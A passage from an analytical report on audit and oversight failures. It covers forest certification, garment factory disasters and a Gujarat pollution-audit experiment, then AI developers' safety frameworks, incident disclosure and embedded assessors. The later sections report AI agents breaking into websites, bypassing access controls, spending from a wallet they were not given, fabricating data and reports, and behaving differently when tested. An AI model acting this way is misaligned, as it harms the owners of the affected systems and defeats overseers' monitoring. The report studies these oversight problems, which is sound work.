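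Certification can protect only the forests it covers. By 2010, all schemes together had certified about 360 million hectares, or 9% of the world's forests, according to Turcotte and colleagues. North America had 58% of that area and Europe 33%, which left less than a tenth for the rest of the world, including nearly all tropical forest. In 2008, FSC certificates covered only about 4% of the Indonesian forest set aside for logging. FSC began as a response to tropical deforestation, but certification gives no incentive to a rancher who burns a forest for pasture, because he has no timber to sell.

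### Illegal timber and the departure of Greenpeace

The label has also appeared on the products of companies accused of buying illegal wood. In 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, accused the Austrian timber company Holzindustrie Schweighofer of buying illegally cut logs in Romania. The company had FSC chain-of-custody certificates and denied knowingly buying illegal wood. After WWF complained, the FSC appointed a panel to investigate. The FSC put the company on probation, then cut ties with it in February 2017.

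The FSC thus showed that it would expel a large company, which the American chemical association never did in the 1990s. But it acted after outsiders had investigated, and it controlled only the use of its label. It could not close a sawmill or prosecute anyone, so the Romanian authorities were still responsible for stopping the illegal logging.

Greenpeace International, which had supported the FSC from the beginning, let its membership lapse in 2018. It no longer trusted the scheme to protect forests consistently, especially in countries where the government was weak or corrupt. It also wanted certification schemes to publish more about the forests they covered. Some national Greenpeace organisations remained members.

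Greenpeace's concern about weak governments has some support. Blackman and colleagues describe interviews in Ecuador and Bolivia that led researchers to conclude that certification was unlikely to bring large environmental benefits where the state could do little to oversee forestry. The mammal study is evidence against that concern. The certified areas had about as many large mammals as recently surveyed reserves in the region. Public reserves in Central Africa sometimes lack the money to stop poachers, whereas logging companies can often pay for guards.

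## Why did factory audits miss lethal hazards?

Clothing brands mostly buy from factories they do not own, often in countries with few government inspectors. In the 1990s journalists and campaigners exposed child labour and other abuses in these factories, and brands responded with codes of conduct for their suppliers. Brands rely on inspections called social audits to check that suppliers follow the codes. In 2012 and 2013, nearly 1,400 people died in two buildings where auditors had inspected factories within the previous year. At Ali Enterprises in Karachi, the auditors overlooked hazards they were supposed to look for. At Rana Plaza, near Dhaka, nobody had hired the auditors to examine the structure, and a major customer ignored the problems they did report.

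### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Pakistan killed more than 250 workers. Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigns for garment workers, reports in its *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* that few could get out because both exits on the second floor were locked, grids covered the windows and there were no fire alarms. An illegal wooden mezzanine also burned quickly and blocked the stairs. According to the Ethical Trading Initiative's *One year after Pakistan's Baldia factory fire*, the factory had approval for one storey and 250 workers, but the company had added two floors and hired 1,500 people.

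Three weeks before the fire, the factory received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. The standard requires a safe and healthy workplace, so auditors were supposed to check for fire hazards. Social Accountability International, the American nonprofit that owns the standard, does not inspect factories itself. An Italian company, RINA, issued the certificate after subcontracting the audit to a Pakistani firm, RI&CA. RI&CA was not accredited for SA8000 work and approved an unusually high share of factories.

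A factory seeking certification normally pays for its own audit. The incentive was even worse in Pakistan, where the government offered to pay for the audit if the factory passed, according to Finnegan's *Responsibility Outsourced* (2013), a report for the American union federation AFL-CIO.

According to *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019), the auditors recorded one building unit instead of three, did not mention the mezzanine, and listed fire-safety training that had never taken place. Social Accountability International said two auditors had spent ten audit days at the factory, but Kelly and colleagues doubt that they ever entered the building that burned. Even if they did, workers may have told them little. Survivors said they had to lie to auditors or lose their jobs.

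RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions then changed. A manager could have locked a door or blocked an exit with piles of jeans in that time, but it is harder to believe that the mezzanine and two of the three building units were built in two months. RINA's audit report might settle the matter, but the company says it cannot release the report for legal reasons.

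Another firm besides RI&CA had also approved the factory. The German discount chain KiK, the factory's main known customer, said an independent auditor had inspected it four times, most recently in December 2011, until "no fire safety findings were left". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* quotes KiK's statement.

The cause of the fire is still disputed. A Pakistani court sentenced two political party workers to death for arson, but the Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026 (The Express Tribune, *Top court acquits two MQM workers*, 2026). Even if it was arson, workers died because they could not get out. Kelly and colleagues cite a computer reconstruction suggesting that a few minor improvements to the building could have saved hundreds of them.

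Survivors and campaigners had little success holding RINA to account. In 2018 they complained to the Italian National Contact Point, the office that promotes the OECD's business guidelines in Italy. The office arranged mediation. The complainants signed the resulting settlement, but RINA denied breaching the guidelines and refused to sign. In *Italy* (2020), the office recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" and do more to assess risks in dangerous industries. It could not compel RINA to do either, and it did not publish the conciliator's report because RINA objected.

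### The collapse of Rana Plaza

The Rana Plaza building collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,130 people. Its owner had built it in 2006 for shops and offices, on a former pond and without proper approvals. The structure was too weak for the weight and vibration of garment machinery and generators. By 2013 it had eight floors, and builders had nearly finished a ninth. Cracks appeared in the columns the day before the collapse, and officials ordered everyone out, but factory managers told their workers to come back.

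Much of the evidence about the audits comes from a lawsuit that victims brought in Ontario against Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) examines the court's findings. New Wave, the largest employer in the building, did about half of its work for Loblaw. Loblaw hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas and chose its "basic social audit", which cost $1,200 and which the factory paid for. For another $2,000, Bureau Veritas offered an audit that included the building's structure.

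The auditors visited New Wave in 2011 and 2012. They reported 30 breaches of Loblaw's code, including a missing factory licence, and noted in 2011 that a seventh storey was under construction. Neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas checked whether anyone had fixed the breaches.

Another company, TÜV Rheinland, audited Phantom Apparel, a factory on a different floor, in June 2012. According to *More for show than safety*, by the European human rights organisation ECCHR, a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an auditing scheme run by brands and retailers, requested the audit. The auditors wrote that the building was of "good construction quality" and had the approvals required by law, though TÜV Rheinland later said that social audits do not cover building safety. According to Kelly and colleagues, the auditors also missed child labour, which TÜV Rheinland agreed they were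 supposed to check for.

The audits in Karachi and Dhaka failed for three reasons, and a remedy for one would not have dealt with the others.

| Cause of failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | Loblaw bought an audit that left out the structure. | Base the checks on the ways workers could die, and send specialists. |
| Bad incentives | Pakistan's government offered to pay for an audit only if the factory passed. | Assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their checks. |
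| No power to compel repair | Nobody made New Wave correct the 30 breaches. | Give someone the right to enforce repairs, and settle who pays for them. |

### When the audit leaves out the danger

The danger at Rana Plaza was foreseeable. In 2005 the Spectrum factory, in the same district, collapsed after its owners had added five illegal floors to a four-storey building, killing 64 people. Auditors had visited that factory repeatedly too. A structural check would also have been cheap. Loblaw imported about 13.5 million garments from 73 Bangladeshi factories between 2007 and 2013. Adding one $2,000 structural check at each factory would have cost $146,000, or about one cent per garment.

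Auditors also have a legal reason to keep their scope narrow. The Ontario courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit before trial. Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* summarises the 2018 appeal ruling, which held that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty to check the structure because it had never undertaken to inspect it. The rule is defensible, since few firms would accept a small job if it made them liable for everything they might have noticed. But it means that auditors increase their legal liability by offering to check more.

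The customer and the auditor can therefore both prefer an audit that misses the worst danger. Workers, engineers or a government could correct this by setting a minimum scope that neither side may reduce. Auditors should also list what they did not examine. TÜV Rheinland's client might have been less reassured by "good construction quality" if the report had also said that no engineer had examined the columns.

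### When auditors depend on the people they audit

A wider audit scope would not have helped at Ali Enterprises, because the standard already covered fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines how the choice of auditor affects results, using nearly 17,000 audits by one large company. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had less training or experience, was all male, or included someone who had audited the factory before.

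These differences are in the violations auditors recorded, and the actual number of violations is unknown. Factories that pay for their own audits may have fewer violations because they are better run. The statistical adjustments reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

In *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021), Kuruvilla judged that nearly half of more than 40,000 audits relied on false or unreliable information. Factories may keep a second set of pay records for auditors or coach workers on what to say. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2010 report in which the Fair Labor Association, an industry-backed monitoring group, found fake wage records at 40% of suppliers. Better training may help auditors catch some of this deception, but they also need an incentive to report it.

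A clothing factory or an AI developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a different one next time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest test costs an auditor 400 more than making up a result, and that reporting a violation loses a client whose future fees are worth 3,000. The auditor then gains 3,400 by lying. If someone else assigns auditors at random and pays them from a common fund, the auditor no longer risks the 3,000, and lying saves only 400. A one-in-five chance of a repeat check would then deter lying if getting caught costs the auditor more than 2,000.

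Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this kind of reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and concerned pollution rather than working conditions. Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit, and the plants had always chosen and paid their own auditors. The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants for two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The rest had new rules:

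- The plant could not choose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the result.
- Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and auditors knew that this might happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their exhaust gases. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as if they had chosen numbers that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more truthfully under the new one. Their skill and character had not changed, so the rules must have caused much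 of the difference.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Those penalties included ordering a plant to close and having its electricity and water cut off.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also dealt with something that technicians can measure a second time. Repeat checks would work for fire exits too, and a surprise visit soon after RI&CA's audit could have tested RINA's claim that conditions were satisfactory at the time. They would work less well for threats against union members, which leave nothing to measure again. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a plant once it knew the truth,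 whereas the auditors in Karachi and Dhaka had no such backing.

### When nobody has to make the repairs

Auditors sometimes did find serious problems. The Tazreen factory in Bangladesh kept operating after Walmart's audit programme gave it a poor rating, and less than a year later, in November 2012, a fire there killed at least 112 workers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* points out that brands enforce price, quantity, quality and delivery date through their purchase contracts but treat codes of conduct and audits as separate, so a supplier risks more from a late shipment than from a bad audit.

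Keeping audit reports confidential makes it easier to do nothing about the problems they find. Kelly and colleagues describe a factory complex in Vietnam that was audited 26 times in 2015 alone. When independent investigators eventually got in, they found wage theft, dozens of health and safety violations, and workers collapsing from heat and overwork. The earlier audit reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors missed these problems or the brands ignored them.

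Unions and campaigners had spent several years trying to get brands to accept stronger obligations. By September 2012 two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had signed an agreement on fire and building safety in Bangladesh, which would take effect only if at least four more large buyers joined. None did, even after the Tazreen fire. Each brand could free ride on the others, and this changed only after a much larger disaster, the Rana Plaza collapse. Within weeks, brands and unions had signed a revised version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

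The Accord dealt with all three causes of failure. Its own engineers inspected factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards, so a brand could not save money by skipping the structural inspection. The engineers worked under an independent chief inspector, and the brands paid for them through a common fund, so no factory could hire or dismiss its inspector. The Accord published every inspection report online in English and Bangla, with photographs and a repair plan. Anyone, including rival brands and the factory's workers, could see which repairs a factory had not finished.

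Workers also had a part in the system through their unions, which held seats on the governing board alongside the brands, under a chair from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. Trainers told workers about their right to refuse unsafe work and how to complain directly to the Accord. This direct channel matters because talking to a visiting auditor can be dangerous. Finnegan describes a woman at a certified factory in Guatemala who, in an interview at the factory, told an auditor about illegal firings and threats. Within a week she received a written death threat.

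The power to compel repairs came from the contract between brands and unions. Brands had to require their suppliers to make repairs on time, and had to stop buying from those that refused. They also had to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. This mattered because the prices brands paid Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13% between 2013 and 2018, according to research cited by Kelly and colleagues. If a brand failed in these duties, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They did so twice, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

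The Accord was still a private agreement, and signing was voluntary. But brands that signed no longer made the final decision on whether they had kept their promises, which is a large difference from most self-regulation, including Responsible Care.

### The Accord and the Alliance compared

Several North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, preferred to set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It set safety standards for members to put into their supply contracts and inspected factories for compliance (Clark and Hadfield, 2020, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*). Unions did not sign the Alliance agreement and could not take a member to arbitration.

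Even so, by the Alliance's own count, its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs by the time it closed at the end of 2018. The Accord reported about 85% when its first term ended in May of that year. These figures do not show that the Alliance worked better, because the Accord covered more than twice as many factories and each programme assessed its own progress. But they make it hard to argue that only a binding contract with unions could have got the repairs done. Both programmes used engineers to look for the hazards that had killed people, and each could bar a factory from supplying any of its members. The Alliance also operated alongside a stricter rival, with journalists watching both, so its record may be a poor guide to how a company-led programme would do alone.

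Serious accidents seem to have become less deadly. Accidents at Bangladeshi garment factories before Rana Plaza included a building collapse that killed 22 people in 2006 and a fire that killed 29 in 2010, as well as the Spectrum and Tazreen disasters. In the ten years after Rana Plaza, no garment factory accident in the country appears to have killed more than 20. But such disasters are rare, and the government also hired more inspectors after 2013, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from either programme.

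*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) provides more direct evidence on the role of workers. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees did little in practice. Boudreau worked with the Alliance to enforce the requirement at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories. These factories complied more fully with the law than the others, and their safety improved slightly, with no sign of lower productivity. Most of the gains came from factories that were already well managed, so a committee may not help much where managers are incompetent or hostile.

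An accident at Multifabs, a factory near Dhaka, shows both what the Accord added to factory auditing and what it left out. By August 2016 its inspectors had identified 143 hazards there and confirmed that the factory had corrected 86 of them. Although this information was public, TÜV Rheinland gave the factory a B for health and safety after a one-day audit under the BSCI scheme and decided that no follow-up was necessary. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs and killed 13 people. The BSCI audit was supposed to cover machinery, but the auditors seem to have relied on the factory having a maintenance schedule. The Accord's engineers had not inspected the boiler because the agreement left boilers to the Bangladeshi government.

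## Do developers follow their own rules and report what they find?

AI developers have closed part of the information gap without outside auditors. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and in 2026 OpenAI disclosed misbehaviour by its models that outsiders could hardly have discovered. But many of the frameworks are too vague for anyone to check whether developers follow them, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government that one of its models had broken into a government website. Developers also cannot report problems they miss, and problems are easier to miss when a model recognises that it is being tested.

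### What the frameworks promise

A rule has to be reasonably definite for anyone to tell whether a company has followed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

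The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework but not published one.

A company that copied the best provision any competitor had adopted on each criterion would score 54%. Suppose one company scores 60% for its risk analysis and nothing for its audits, while another scores the reverse. Each averages 30%, but a company that copied the stronger part of each framework would score 60%. The gap between 18% and 54% therefore measures how much more companies could promise without inventing new provisions. They can't easily dismiss these provisions as impractical, because at least one competitor has already adopted each of them.

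The gap between the median company's score and what a company could score by copying other companies is greatest in governance, where the median is 20% and copying would raise a company to 75%. Anthropic scored 75% for giving a senior executive responsibility for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help much less with dangers nobody has thought of yet, since no company scored above 10% for committing to look for them.

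The low scores are harder to interpret. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company takes 18% of the precautions it should. They also scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly, and a company could score well by making detailed promises and then breaking them. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A capability threshold could also score well even if it were set too high to catch anything dangerous.

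Rankings depend on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues also have a possible conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third in their ranking. SaferAI discloses this and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check its judgement. Few of the frameworks make it as easy for outsiders to check the companies.

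### What companies could show for their pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the sixteen signers had met them. The signers included Apple, which joined in July 2024.

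Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). The results for individual indicators are more informative than these totals.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Reports which uses its model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
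| Tests for every kind of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

Every company reported its model's capabilities, which it would probably have done without a pledge, since capabilities attract customers. Even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, and both had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

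Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen offered no public evidence that they had met any part of this commitment, and none met all of it. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average across all sixteen can't exceed about 21%.

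A company may have kept its word and still scored zero. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own. Describing security in detail might also help thieves. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to meet it, so companies did not have to stay completely silent.

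The scoring was generous in other places. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signers. This fits the theory that prominent firms lead self-regulation because they have the most reputation to lose. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signers' business practices already matched the commitments better. If so, the pledge may have changed little.

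### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a developer will act on its own tests. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, so shelving it had a commercial cost.

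OpenAI probably lost little by this decision, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company was also under unusual pressure. Its models had attacked other organisations that summer, and its president signed the White House accord the day after the decision. It might have decided differently under less pressure. Outsiders would also struggle to notice if a model failed a company's tests and the company released it anyway.

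### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The most serious of that summer's attacks was on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI published a technical report in August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company admitted missing early signs of trouble. A monitoring tool had raised an alert in June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

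The company's report was fairly candid, but journalists later added that, months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The New York Times saw the messages and published the story, which The Straits Times also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

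Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but the exchange shows a weakness in any system where the same executives are responsible for both safety and release dates. The employees gave relevant information to the people with the power to act, so the failure inside OpenAI was not a lack of information. Everyone outside the company lacked that information until somebody leaked the emails.

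### Nineteen incidents

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models and promised to disclose such incidents more systematically. Its new disclosure framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A month later the list had grown to 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most of the incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

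The reports contain details that no outsider could have supplied. In one case, a government website blocked a model from getting hospital data, so the model bypassed the controls and downloaded 24 years of records. Its written reasoning, the notes that a model produces as it works through a task, repeatedly expressed doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

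A company that cared only about its image would probably not have published these details. Other developers can also use them to look for the same behaviour in their own models. But the details were published too late to help the owners of the affected systems respond quickly. The best-documented example of this delay is the breach in Australia.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed Services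 Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

For up to 54 days, OpenAI had evidence of the breach in its logs but apparently had not found it. It then knew about the breach for at least another 29 days without telling the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, and OpenAI could have avoided the second by emailing the agency when it found the breach.

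OpenAI sent its message to a government inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after it arrived. The Australian prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). That is fair, but the government caused part of the delay. Even if a developer promises to report every breach within a day, someone has to be ready to receive the report and act on it.

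### Why companies disclose

Fear of discovery is one reason to disclose an incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting an incident does 10 units of harm to a company's reputation, while hiding it does 50 if somebody finds out. The company is better off admitting it if the chance of discovery is greater than one in five. That chance may be high when a model breaks into somebody else's computer, because the victim also has records, but it is close to zero when a model fabricates data in an internal test.

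The history of OpenAI's disclosure framework partly supports this explanation. On 4 September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. They had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a post quoted by Gizmodo, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

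Fear of discovery does not explain every disclosure, though. The first six reports included cases that outsiders had little chance of finding, in which models tried to conceal mistakes or fabricate data during training or evaluation. OpenAI may have wanted a reputation for candour, or expected investigators to obtain its records anyway. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked real systems, but only in the weeks after OpenAI's admission. Perhaps that admission prompted them to search their own logs, or made it less embarrassing to report what they had found.

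The law seems to have contributed little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

### Could outsiders notice an omission?

Outsiders can sometimes find incidents that a developer has left out of its reports, if its models leave traces on other people's computers. On 23 September Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published evidence of further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on the University of New Mexico's digital library. According to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), Transluce found strong evidence of such activity as early as March and signs that it continued into mid-September, after OpenAI had announced stricter controls.

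A week later Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, traced OpenAI's agents to 55 websites, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents collected was public. Asymmetric had begun investigating only days earlier, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). If a small team could find this much so quickly, OpenAI could presumably have found it sooner. Nolan raises the possibility that OpenAI withheld incidents, or that it did not know how far the activity extended. The public evidence does not show which is right. A duty to report would help with withheld incidents, but not with incidents a company has missed because it has not searched its logs.

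Outsiders cannot make a similar search for misbehaviour that stays within a company. OpenAI's list contains 19 incidents, but readers cannot tell how many the company found. Nor could outsiders verify the statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in early October that more disclosures would follow but that none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

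The number of incidents is also a poor way to compare companies. A developer that reviews billions of runs will find more misbehaviour than one that reviews a few thousand, even if its models behave better. If journalists and customers treat a higher count as a sign of worse conduct, they give companies a reason to stop looking for misbehaviour.

### When the developer is fooled too

A thorough search can still miss problems if models behave differently when observed. In research from December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described AI systems as becoming harder to monitor and found that models often consider whether they are being tested.

 

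This weakens the evidence from a passed test much more than the evidence from a failed one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all new models would misbehave in ordinary use. A test catches four-fifths of these bad models, and good models always pass. A model that passes then has a 17% chance of being bad. Now suppose that bad models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 16% of bad models, and a model that passes has a 46% chance of being bad, close to the 50% chance before the test.

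A failed test would still be strong evidence in this example, because good models never fail. OpenAI therefore had good reason to act on GPT-6.1 Astra's results. But a developer that honestly publishes a passing result may still mislead its readers.

Developers can also look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, which is where OpenAI found its models' doubts about the hospital data and the cryptocurrency wallet. But OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found that this reasoning now revealed much less about potential misbehaviour, Fortune reports. Automated checks have problems too. In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the break-in and marked some of the answers correct. On 6 October, another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, according to Forlini.

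OpenAI acknowledged this uncertainty when it published its first six reports, saying that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Such an admission helps outsiders decide how far to trust a clean test result, but they cannot use it to predict how the model will behave.

### Which information is reliable?

Developers report most reliably when doing so helps them sell a product or when someone else could reveal what they left out. The table shows how this applies to the main kinds of information an overseer would want.

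| Information | Do developers supply it reliably? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Yes | Capabilities attract customers. |
| The company's safety rules | Partly | Many large developers publish them, but often in vague terms. |
| Test results that count against a release | Uncertain | Outsiders rarely learn of a bad result that the company ignored. |
| Attacks on other people's systems | Eventually | Victims and researchers can find traces, but the company controls the timing. |
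| Misbehaviour inside the company | Uncertain | Only the company can search its logs. |
| Safety warnings from staff | No | They embarrass the executives who would have to publish them. |
| How a model behaves when it does not suspect a test | No | The developer may not know. |

Developers could make their incident reports more useful with little extra work by stating how many runs they searched, what they searched for, when they discovered each incident, and when they told the people affected. Readers could then judge whether a company that reported few incidents had searched thoroughly. Confirming these details would still require someone with access to the logs, such as the outside assessors that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let in.

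## Can auditors chosen by AI developers be trusted?

METR and Transluce, two nonprofits that now assess frontier AI companies from the inside, take no fee from those companies, so they have less reason to please them than the auditors in Karachi and Dhaka had to please their clients. But the developer still chooses its assessors, controls what they may examine, and can remove evidence from what they publish. Readers can probably trust these assessors to report their findings honestly, but it is much harder to judge whether they were able to look in the right places.

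Both groups are embedded assessors, outsiders who work in a company's offices with access to some of its internal systems. Until recently, outside testers mostly examined models through external interfaces before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding lets assessors examine more closely how a company uses its own models, under stronger security.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

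On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". It said that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some of its safety evidence would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

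METR had already started studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research that August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and drew on some fifteen interviews and internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

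The public cannot check that estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to reveal that the evidence had been removed and to list the important evidence it could not discuss.

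The British parliamentary committee that listed ten gaps in AI oversight asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has a good reason to keep such details from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep them from every public body, since the UK's AI Security Institute already works with it on security and could perhaps have read them in private.

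Even with the redactions, the public learned something from METR's access. Anthropic had announced in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but nobody outside the company could have known from it how close the estimate was to two.

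### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The company announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes several of the assignments and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

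- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models work covertly against the company's intentions.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run it sets its own priorities. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring.
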